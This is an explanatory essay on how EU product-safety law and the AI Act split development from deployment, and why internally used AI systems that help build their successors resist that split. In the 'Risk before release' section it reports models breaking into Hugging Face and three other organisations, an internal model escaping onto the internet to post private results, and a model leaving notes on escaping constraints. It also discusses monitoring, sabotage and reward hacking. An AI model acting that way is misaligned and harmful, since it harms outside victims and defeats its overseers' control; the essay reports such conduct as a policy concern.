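# AI Regulation That Separates Development from Deployment, and the Systems That Belong to Both Stages

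## How product-safety law separates development from deployment

Much of the law on artificial intelligence (AI) takes its structure from product-safety law. A company develops a system, assesses it against a list of requirements and then releases it. This order is based on the develop-then-deploy model, the legal assumption that development ends before deployment begins and that most of the company's legal duties start at release.

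AI developers now use their own systems for daily work, including AI research automation, the use of AI systems to help design, train and test AI systems. A dual-role system does operational work for its developer and also contributes to building or improving AI systems, so it is both in operation and part of development. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares one European and three American frameworks and finds that such systems are hard to classify under rules built around a "develop-then-deploy sequence". Difficulty in classifying a system does not determine whether a law covers it, and a law that clearly covers it may still require almost nothing of its developer.

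The European Union (EU) explicitly separates development from deployment in its AI Act of 2024, which follows a pattern that legislators first worked out for machines, toys and medical devices.

### The path of an ordinary product

EU product law consists of separate acts for machinery, lifts, toys and other products, which share a common design called the New Legislative Framework. The European Commission, the EU's executive, lists its parts as follows: a 2008 regulation on accreditation and market surveillance, a 2008 decision that serves as a template for later product laws, and a 2019 regulation on surveillance and compliance. The usual handbook is the Commission's *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022). The guide is not binding, but *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), a note from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, describes it as key to interpreting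 the rules.

A company that builds packaging machines, for example, begins with a risk assessment and designs the machine to meet the essential requirements, which are the safety goals in machinery law. Its engineers must consider how an average user might reasonably use the machine, not just the uses described in the manual, and machinery law also requires them to allow for foreseeable misuse. The company then carries out a conformity assessment, the procedure by which a manufacturer shows that its product meets the requirements. Manufacturers can do this alone for some products, but for others they must bring in a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for the task. The manufacturer also compiles a technical file, signs an EU declaration of conformity and fixes the CE mark to the machine. According to the European Commission's slides *The Blue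 Guide* (2024), the mark is the manufacturer's own declaration that the product meets all the essential requirements, and only the manufacturer may affix it.

The manufacturer must have finished all these steps by the time it places the machine on the market, which the European Commission calls "the most decisive point in time" for the application of the rules. A product is placed on the market when it is first made available on the Union market, meaning supplied for distribution, consumption or use in the course of a commercial activity, for money or free of charge. This requires an offer or agreement between at least two parties to transfer ownership, possession or some other right. Manufacture must also be complete, so a contract for a machine that has not yet been built does not place it on the market. The rule applies to each individual machine, not to the model line, so a unit that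 reaches the market after the law changes has to meet the new law, even if an identical unit went on sale lawfully the year before.

Several activities do not count as placing a product on the market. A manufacturer can send pre-production units to another firm for testing, and the law treats those units as still in the stage of manufacture. It can run a prototype at a trade fair if experts operate it, public contact with it is restricted, and a visible sign warns that the product is not yet ready for the market. It can also generally build a machine for its own use.

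Some product laws have a second trigger for legal duties, called putting into service, which is the first use of a product in the Union by its end user for its intended purpose. It applies to machinery, lifts, measuring instruments and medical devices, among others. Where an employer supplies a product to its staff, their first use counts. A machine that has already been sold lawfully usually needs no new proof of compliance when it is put into service. Proof is required at that point only if the product never passed through the market, cannot work until someone assembles or installs it, or could have been affected by transport or storage. Medical devices follow the same route as the packaging machine, and medical-device law also covers software, since a computer program with certain features counts as a device in its own right.

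Once the machine is on the market, national market surveillance authorities can check it, using methods that range from reviewing paperwork to laboratory examination. They judge it by its intended purpose and by the conditions of use that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. An ordinary repair does not require a new assessment, but a large overhaul can turn the machine into a new product that does. Under the Commission's test, this happens when three conditions are met: the overhaul changes the machine's performance, purpose or type in a way that was not foreseen in the first risk assessment; the hazard changes or the risk grows; and someone then supplies the machine or puts it into service. The same test applies to software updates. Whoever made the change takes over the manufacturer's obligations, but does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. These rules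 work best when changes are occasional and someone notices the large ones.

### Why the duties sit at the market boundary

A machine's design is settled by the time it is ready for sale, so an assessor can test a unit and read the technical file with some confidence that both match what the customer will get. Earlier tests would assess a design that could still change, while correcting a design fault after sale means visiting every factory that bought the machine. The EU's Machinery Regulation is based on a related idea. In the recitals (the explanatory preamble) of the adopted text, the Council of the European Union states that safe design and construction, together with proper installation and maintenance, can reduce the social cost of machinery accidents.

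Most people are also first exposed to the machine after it crosses this boundary, when they have only the manual and the CE mark to rely on. Before then, the people near it are largely the manufacturer's own engineers, who know its faults and can switch it off.

Regulators can also observe a sale, because someone advertises the product, ships it and puts a name and address on it. If a machine comes from outside the EU, the authorities can check it before customs releases it into circulation. An online offer aimed at buyers in the EU already counts as making the product available, so an authority can demand information on the basis of that offer. Similarly, Kwon and Casper observe that regulators learn about publicly released AI systems through user reports, outside researchers' analysis, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny, whatever the company itself chooses to disclose.

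EU product laws focus on the point when goods enter the market partly for reasons that have more to do with the EU's powers than with safety. The laws rest on treaty provisions about the internal market, and their purpose is to let goods move freely. A manufacturer that meets one set of requirements can sell its product in every member state, and no member state may block the compliant product or insist on modifications to it.

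Regulating products when they enter the market suits goods whose main dangers arise once they reach customers, but oversight can also begin earlier. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear power, where the US regulator keeps inspectors on site, and to medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. In both fields, the authorities are involved early, when the least is known about the risks.

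### How the AI Act took over the structure

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) explicitly builds on product-safety law. Under recital 9, its rules on placing high-risk AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them should be consistent with the New Legislative Framework. The Act classifies systems as high-risk because of the harm they could do to health, safety or fundamental rights. A company that provides one follows much the same sequence as the maker of the packaging machine, with technical documentation, a conformity assessment, a declaration of conformity and a CE mark, and then monitoring once the system is in use. Under recital 8, goods and services can move freely across the EU market in return for following common rules.

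The AI Act also borrows vocabulary from EU product law. RTR, an Austrian regulator that runs an advice service on the Act, traces importers, distributors and the Act's other actors to that body of law, including the Medical Devices Regulation, and notes that terms such as "placing on the market" and "putting into service" are not new. Lawyers therefore consult the Blue Guide when the Act leaves a word undefined. Pistillo (2026) does so for "commercial activity" in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, and justifies it by citing the scholars Claire Boine and David Rolnick, who consider the Act "rooted in classic EU product safety law".

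The AI Act's wording shows how much it relies on market terms. Recital 1 describes a legal framework for the development, placing on the market, putting into service and use of AI systems, but the item on harmonised rules in Article 1's list of subjects names only the last three. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation together in July 2026, left this wording unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* confirms. The rules still affect development, but mostly through what a company must have ready when it places a system on the market or puts it into service. The main exception concerns the most powerful models, whose providers must manage certain risks throughout the life cycle, including before the model reaches the market.

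The borrowed structure also had to cover a kind of product it did not originally describe. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for "adaptiveness after deployment", which recital 12 explains as a self-learning capacity that lets a system change during use.

### Models, systems and the organisations responsible for them

An AI model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. An AI system is a model joined to tools, permissions and interfaces so that it can act. The difference matters because one model can be part of several systems with quite different powers. A public chatbot cannot run code on its developer's servers, as Kwon and Casper point out, whereas an internal research system built on the same model might be able to do so and also launch training runs. The AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can competently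 perform a wide range of distinct tasks, such as the language models behind commercial chatbots.

The Act assigns most duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has someone else develop it, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A software firm that sells a program for sorting job applications is a provider, and an employer that uses it is a deployer. One organisation can hold both roles.

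The Act keeps the product-law meaning of "placing on the market", the first making available on the Union market, and applies it to both systems and general-purpose models. "Putting into service" applies only to systems and means supplying one for first use by a deployer, or for the provider's own use in the Union, in line with its intended purpose.

AI companies and researchers use the term "internal deployment", which has no exact equivalent in the Act, to mean making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper distinguish it from development, when people are still building the tool and it is not yet operational. An internally deployed system performs tasks and produces value, but only for the organisation that made it. Pistillo notes that internal deployment can precede public release or last for the system's entire life, and that the term is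 generally broader than the Act's notion of a deployer. Release, or external deployment, means making a model or system available to anyone outside the developer.

### The three assumptions that AI law inherited

Kwon and Casper attribute the gaps they find in AI law to three assumptions from the regulation of product markets:

- development and deployment are distinct in time;
- risk comes from external use;
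- duties attach at market entry.

The Blue Guide clearly separates development from deployment in time. Manufacture must be complete before anyone can place a product on the market, and a test unit is still in manufacture even while another firm is running it. The compliance routine that Kwon and Casper describe depends on this separation. A company assesses a stable product at a defined point, certifies it, reviews it at intervals and responds if problems emerge. If the product isn't stable, or there is no particular day when it is deployed, there is no obvious date for the initial assessment.

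Product-safety duties can also fairly be described as attaching at market entry, but they affect work done long before then. A manufacturer can't produce a risk assessment and test results on the day of the first sale, so the law shapes development without placing it under supervision. But if a product doesn't need assessment by a notified body, outsiders may not examine its design until it is on the market.

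The assumption that risk comes from external use fits product law least well. Product law has never applied only to sales. Some of its acts also cover things that a company makes for its own use, and the European Commission gives as examples the laws on machinery, measuring instruments, equipment for explosive atmospheres and civil explosives. A press built in a factory's own workshop can crush a hand just as a purchased one can. Under these laws, the first use of such a press can bring the duties into force, even if it is never sold and nobody outside the company ever touches it.

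*The New Blue* (2022), from the law firm Cooley, describes an apparent conflict between new wording on employees in the 2022 edition of the guide and the old rule that making a product for one's own use does not place it on the market. The conflict eases if placing on the market and putting into service are separate triggers. A company that builds a press for its own staff has not placed it on the market, but has put it into service. The AI Act's definition of putting into service includes the words "own use", although Pistillo stresses that whether the Act covers internal deployment remains an open question.

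## AI systems at work inside the companies that develop them

An AI company can use a model for its own work while still training it, and some of that work goes into building the next model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an unusually detailed account of this practice, *When AI builds itself*, in June 2026. It divides the making of a leading model into engineering (writing code, running computing infrastructure and supervising training runs) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting results), and Claude now does some of both.

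### How a system in use feeds development

Training a model takes a lot of ordinary software. One program adjusts the network's numbers, and others prepare the data or spread the work across thousands of chips. At Anthropic, agents now do much of the programming. Agents are AI systems that can carry out a long series of actions, such as editing files and running code, with little guidance. An agent proposes a change, an automated reviewer checks it for bugs and security flaws, and an engineer directs and reviews the work. If the change is to training software, the next model depends on it.

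An AI system that does maintenance can also belong to both stages. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days. Claude was repairing a computer system in daily use for training models.

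Agents also run experiments. With each release, Anthropic asks the new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, while still passing fixed correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic cautions that the gain depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, so real training runs would not necessarily speed up by a similar amount.

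In another trial, agents designed their own experiments on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

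An AI system in use inside a company can also generate or curate training data for the next model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) cites the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts, which lists this among the uses of AI in AI development, along with writing training software and helping to design chips. A model might write worked solutions to mathematics problems, or filter out the poor pages from millions collected from the web. Its successor then learns from text that the earlier model wrote or kept, and errors in that text can persist after the earlier model is retired.

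In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A simple program can score code by running tests, but scoring an essay or a research plan takes judgement. People are too slow to judge millions of attempts, so a developer can have a second model do it. The model being trained then learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly, even where those scores are mistaken.

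Models check other models' work as well. When Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over past changes to its code, the reviewer caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai service. Anthropic also monitors its AI agents, about 30,000 of which were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor examines every action before an agent can carry it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. Because people review so few cases, the faults they notice depend largely on the quality of the automated checks.

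### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduces a coding agent that combines the company's Gemini language models with automatic evaluators. The agent works on problems whose solutions a computer can check and score. A component called the prompt sampler assembles a request, and two Gemini models respond with candidate programs. Gemini Flash, the faster model, produces a wide range of ideas, while the more powerful Gemini Pro explores fewer in greater depth. The evaluators run and score each candidate, and a database stores the results. An evolutionary algorithm then picks which programs to include in the next round of requests, so that the models can improve on good solutions.

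Google uses some of AlphaEvolve's results in its own operations. One is a scheduling rule for Borg, the system that organises the work of Google's data centres. The rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average, and by May 2025 it had been in production for over a year. AlphaEvolve also proposed removing unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit, and Google adopted the change for a forthcoming version of its AI chip after verifying that the circuit still worked.

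Other results were used in training AI models. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which language models perform constantly. This sped up an important component of Gemini's software by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini, so it was helping to train the models it runs on. Google DeepMind also reports that optimising such components now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

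A saving of 1% is valuable to a company with Google's computing costs, but a system that can find one is still far from designing its own successor. AlphaEvolve works only where a computer can score the answer, and Google put a piece of readable code into its data centres, not AlphaEvolve itself.

Even so, AlphaEvolve was doing useful work at Google before its release. Google's data centres had been running its scheduling rule since before mid-May 2024. Outside customers first got access through a private preview, and general availability followed in July 2026, according to Anant Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google. According to a summary on the aggregator daily.dev, Google still uses AlphaEvolve in chip design and infrastructure, and the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its own models.

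### Models in use before their training ends

Companies also use models that they have not finished training. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical document published with the model, Anthropic writes that it "deployed several snapshots" (copies of the network saved partway through training) internally during late-stage training. In the passage, which Pistillo quotes, Anthropic calls the use provisional but adds that uptake broadened over time. Some of this was evaluation, which counts as development under any interpretation. But Anthropic lists internal use separately from evaluation, so people at the company had begun using the model while it was still being changed.

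Other system cards that Pistillo collects also describe internal use before release. Anthropic used versions of Opus 4.7 "substantially" before releasing it, and OpenAI mentions internal use of a pre-final version of GPT-5.5. The practice goes back at least to GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before its public release in 2023.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models, whose training runs ended in July, in August to September and in September to October 2026. Anthropic's staff were already using its most capable internal model for their work.

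### How much of the work AI does

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. Both numbers are self-reported, and counting lines doesn't measure how difficult the code was to write. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but for that reason it considers this figure almost certainly an overstatement of the true gain in productivity.

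Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is an attempt to measure the whole of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it together with data on the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power, so that the public can follow what happens inside AI companies. The index uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI:

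- AL0 means that AI has no part in the work.
- At AL3, AI collaborates: it can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI leads: it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI works with full autonomy.

Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it. This measure is also self-reported. Anthropic compiled it from Slack messages and other internal records, and no standard method exists for other companies to produce a comparable number. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

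Stix and colleagues cite an older figure for Google, from a 2024 report that AI systems generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. That figure also came from the company, and "new code" at Google may not mean the same as merged code at Anthropic, so we can't tell from the two figures which company has automated more.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set the goals of an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that it had reached the first goal, by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, performs well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on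 the road to self-improving AI*, that more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks had needed human intervention.

Anthropic has run into a similar constraint. According to an internal study it published in October 2026, its agents' combined working hours passed those of its staff in March. Yet agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. A Russian news report on the study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), points out that agent hours measure running time and do not prove that the agents did useful work. In some teams, reading all of Claude's output could take more than half the working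 week.

Choosing what to work on remains harder to automate. Anthropic deliberately selected 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unproductive path, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. But on another 127 moments, when the human's next move was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

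### Whether AI has sped development up

A company can hand much of its work to AI without progressing faster, because checking the AI's work may take up the time people save. Staff surveys are a poor guide to how much faster a company is progressing. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent reported about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without AI, but Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI systems, reviewed the survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions (METR, 2026).

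According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. As of September 2026, it had not yet claimed that its pace had doubled. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a higher estimate in November. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

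Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot easily check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make checking harder, but defends them because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but considers it hard to say by how much.

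METR's estimate depends partly on models that the public has never used. thezvi observes that the scores of these internal models make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed, though someone who looked only at released models could still argue this. An authority that relied only on releases would have missed some of the best evidence of the acceleration.

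As part of its safety commitments, Anthropic watches for signs that AI is speeding up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Risk before release

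In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* challenged the assumption that risk comes from external use. It identified three dangers to the public that tests before release do little or nothing to prevent. Such tests make sense for cars and children's toys, where the danger is mainly to the consumer, and METR accepts that they are probably necessary for AI as well.

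A powerful AI model can cause harm before its developer releases it. Someone could steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, and use the model without the developer's restrictions. A company can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use, but the weights can still be stolen for as long as it keeps them. Employees could also misuse the model before anyone outside knows that it exists. An AI agent could pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers, and this could happen even during training. METR therefore recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and securing the weights and monitoring internal use from early on.

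METR cited no actual incidents when it made this argument. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents relevant to its concern about agents.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes two cases at OpenAI. In one, the company was testing the hacking abilities of a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, and of a more capable model that it called "pre-release". The models broke into a database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools and content and held the answers to the test. Hugging Face was neither OpenAI's customer nor a user of the models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not passengers.

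The other case involved an unreleased model that OpenAI was using internally. OpenAI had told it to keep its benchmark results private, but it got onto the internet and posted them publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Transformer does not mention any outside victim. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and redeployed it internally. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon praised the decision to take down "a well loved system" even though it set back "internal acceleration", so the model was evidently helping with the company's work. OpenAI disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

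Anthropic's disclosure involved more victims. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations. Anthropic said the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 also ran on 15 systems.

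The Hugging Face and Anthropic cases harmed outsiders, although both companies described the activity as testing. This is strong evidence against the assumption that risk comes only from external use. But it supports only one part of METR's argument, because none of these incidents involved stolen weights or an employee misusing a model.

### The reply that these were failures of test security

A defender of the two-stage model can accept these facts and still argue that they don't justify AI-specific duties before release. On this view, the companies failed to secure their test environments, much as a laboratory might fail to contain a chemical. Laws against unauthorised computer access apply whether or not the software is on sale, and victims can sue for their losses. New duties could also burden safety testing, during which most of the known breaches occurred. A company that had never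 tested its models' hacking abilities might have avoided the incidents but learned less about the danger.

The reply works best for the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, where identifiable victims suffered the kinds of intrusion that the law already recognises. Even there, existing law mostly applies after the damage is done. Legislators wrote computer-intrusion offences mainly for people who break in deliberately, so they fit poorly if no employee intended the attack. A civil claim is of little use to a victim that never discovers the breach or cannot trace it to an AI company. Whether the company must report the breach to an authority is a separate question.

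Test security is also less relevant to a model that employees use for research every day. Transformer describes how such a model could alter a few numbers, bury inconvenient results or steer researchers towards unproductive ideas. No public evidence shows that a model has corrupted a company's research in this way, although Reuters reported that an internal OpenAI model had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. Such sabotage would not involve breaking into anyone else's computers, since the model would already have permission to work on the experiments. The damage could reach the public through the next model the company releases.

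## Why a system with two roles resists classification

A model that employees use for research every day usually does other work too. At Anthropic, Claude also writes code and repairs the computing cluster. Lawyers then have to ask whether such a system is still in development or already deployed. An invented example makes the difficulty easier to see by combining the facts that complicate the answer.

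### The example agent

The example agent is an AI system that a company has built for use only by its own staff. It combines a general-purpose AI model with tools for editing code, running programs and starting training jobs. Some of the engineers who use it work in an EU office.

On one ordinary day, the agent does three jobs. In the morning it fixes a bug in the code that serves the company's customers. At midday it writes part of the program that will train its successor. In the afternoon it grades several thousand answers, including some it wrote itself, to practice questions. The company keeps the best answers to train both the successor and the agent itself, which it updates every week. Several copies of the agent run at once with different permissions, and some of them pass work on to other AI systems.

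Companies already combine roles like these. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

### The argument in five steps

Kwon and Casper write that the boundaries between development, testing and deployment "resist clean regulatory line-drawing" when a system serves two purposes. A company that automates part of its research with an AI system is using it operationally, since the system does its intended job and produces value. The same work may also refine the system or yield data for improving it, which would make the work part of development and testing too.

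Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. The law attaches different duties to development and to deployment.
2. Every activity must therefore count as one or the other.
3. Four tests are available: when the activity takes place, what it is for, who receives the system, and which object the law is classifying.
4. For the example agent, each test gives two answers or none.
5. The company can then choose whichever label suits it.

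If every step of the argument holds, the law needs a further rule to classify a system with two roles. The first step is broadly right, since some duties apply when a system enters the market, but the others need closer examination.

### Four tests on one agent

Timing works well for a packaging machine because the manufacturer finishes it, a customer buys it, and someone uses it, in that order. But the example agent was already doing useful work while its engineers were still training it. The company may never transfer it to anyone, and because it gets weekly updates, it has no completion date. Kwon and Casper observe that a model can move gradually from experimental use to operational reliance, with no clear moment of deployment.

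Technological change has split legal categories in this way before. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, gives the example of the word "mother". Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who gave birth to a child was always its genetic mother. Leaving adoption aside, a rule that gave custody to the mother needed no further definition until these could be two different women. "Deployment" has a similar problem, since it combines completion, transfer and first use, which the example agent separates. The word alone therefore doesn't determine which of these events is the trigger, though a legislator can still choose one.

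The agent's purposes are also mixed. The morning repair serves customers and the midday programming serves development. The afternoon grading serves both, because it shows the company how well the present agent performs and produces data for the next one. Counting hours would not reveal the main purpose, since ten minutes spent on training code could have more effect than a whole day of repairs. Sometimes a company cannot know the purpose of research in advance. Pistillo imagines an AI system doing general scientific research that works out a new way for models to learn. When its developer later adopts that method as the basis for future models, the research becomes product development.

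The recipient test is clearer than the argument suggests. Only the company's staff can use the example agent, so it counts as internally deployed under the definition that Stix and colleagues use, which requires access to be exclusive to the developer. But the test doesn't settle whether the staff are developing the agent or operating it, and its result depends on who has access, which may have little to do with the risk. If the company started selling access to the agent, the agent would no longer be exclusively internal, but its work on the successor would be the same.

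For this reason, Charnock and colleagues reject the exclusive definition. They define an internally deployed model by its "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes the developer's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. These tasks include machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining the core systems for development and deployment. All three of the example agent's jobs fit, provided the customer-serving code is part of those core systems. Charnock and colleagues reserve the term "unreleased models" for models that only, or almost only, the developer can use. These models pose a further danger because outsiders find it especially hard to judge how much harm a thief could do with one. The task-based definition covers the agent easily, partly because Charnock and colleagues are asking what a company should disclose, which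 doesn't require sorting each job into development or deployment.

Identifying the object to classify causes more trouble. A packaging machine is a single thing with a serial number, but "the example agent" could mean the trained model, the system built around it, one running copy or the whole set of connected copies. Kwon and Casper describe an internal system of this kind as a node in a changing network, able to call on other AI systems, alter the code they depend on and launch training runs that change how systems behave later. A single assessed system can also split into variants that develop separately. Two lawyers could classify the agent differently and both be right, if one looked at a running copy, which is in operation, and the other looked at the model, which is in development because the company updates it every week.

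### How far the company can choose the label

Some legal tests depend heavily on what the developer says. In the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, the promotional and sales materials and the technical documentation. Pistillo infers that if a provider intends to deploy a system internally, internal deployment is arguably its intended purpose. An internal tool has no advertisements that an authority could compare with the documentation, nor customers who could be misled. The company could call the example agent a research assistant without changing what it does. Similarly, Kwon and Casper point out that when a system speeds up work on its successor, the company describes this as research and development, but the system's function is operational.

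This control is weaker than the argument assumes. Market surveillance authorities already judge a machine by its reasonably foreseeable use as well as its stated purpose. An inspector who finds the example agent repairing customer software doesn't have to accept the label "research assistant" in its documentation. But the inspector has to know about the repairs, and for an internal system, inspectors usually learn such things from the company. The fifth step is therefore mainly about who has the information. More precise definitions would help only if someone outside the company could check the facts.

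### Vagueness, overlap and omission

"Hard to classify" can describe three different failures in a law, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

A category is vague if its definition doesn't say where it begins. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most powerful AI models, require large developers to review their risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to how long the company has used the model, how much work the model does, how closely the model connects with other systems, or how much the company relies on its output.

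A vague rule can still settle most cases. Bennett Moses discusses the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park. A car is certainly a vehicle, even though it is doubtful whether roller skates are. The example agent works all day on several important jobs, so its use would be extensive on almost any reading. It is less clear whether its use was extensive in the first few weeks, when perhaps three engineers were trying it out.

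Legislators can reduce this sort of vagueness by defining the term, although they may have reasons not to. As Bennett Moses notes, a vague term can discourage people from adjusting their conduct to stay just outside a legal boundary. If the law set the limit at 1,000 hours of internal use, a company could stop at 999 and continue with a slightly altered copy of the system. She also distinguishes ordinary vagueness, which a thoughtful drafter can reduce, from uncertainty that arises because nobody foresaw a new technology. "Extensively" is ordinary vagueness, since the legislators were writing about internal use and could have defined the word.

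The two categories overlap in the agent's midday programming, which is development because it helps produce a new model, and is also operational use of an existing system. Defining either category better might not remove the overlap, since both descriptions are accurate. The law needs a rule for what follows when both apply.

Early railway law shows what can happen when a new technology fits two legal categories. Bennett Moses recounts how Illinois judges had to decide whether a railway line was more like a highway or more like private property, which affected liability for injured animals. In one case the state's Supreme Court treated the line as a public thoroughfare, which supported the argument that the railway had no duty to fence it. A later decision treated the line as more like private property, and the railway won again. Bennett Moses considers the outcome inconsistent and arguably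 unfair.

Omission occurs when the system's category imposes no duty that matters. The clearest example in Kwon and Casper's comparison is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. The bill defines deployment as release or access "outside the custody of the developer" and prohibits developers from deploying an advanced system without complying with its rules. The example agent never leaves the company's custody, so it is not deployed and the prohibition does not apply to it. The bill does require covered developers to hand over materials such as code and model weights on request, but officials can't request them from a company they don't know about.

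The agent's status under that definition is clear. To regulate it, a legislator would have to write a new duty or widen an old one, and refining the word "deploy" would do neither. The five-step argument obscures this because it assumes every gap results from confusion over labels.

### Why one activity can have two sets of duties

The weakest step is the second, that every activity must count as either development or deployment. People and companies routinely have several legal roles at once. A firm that builds a press for its own workshop has duties as both a manufacturer and an employer. In Bennett Moses' account, railways could count as property owners, carriers, operators of dangerous machines, holders of corporate charters and providers of a public service.

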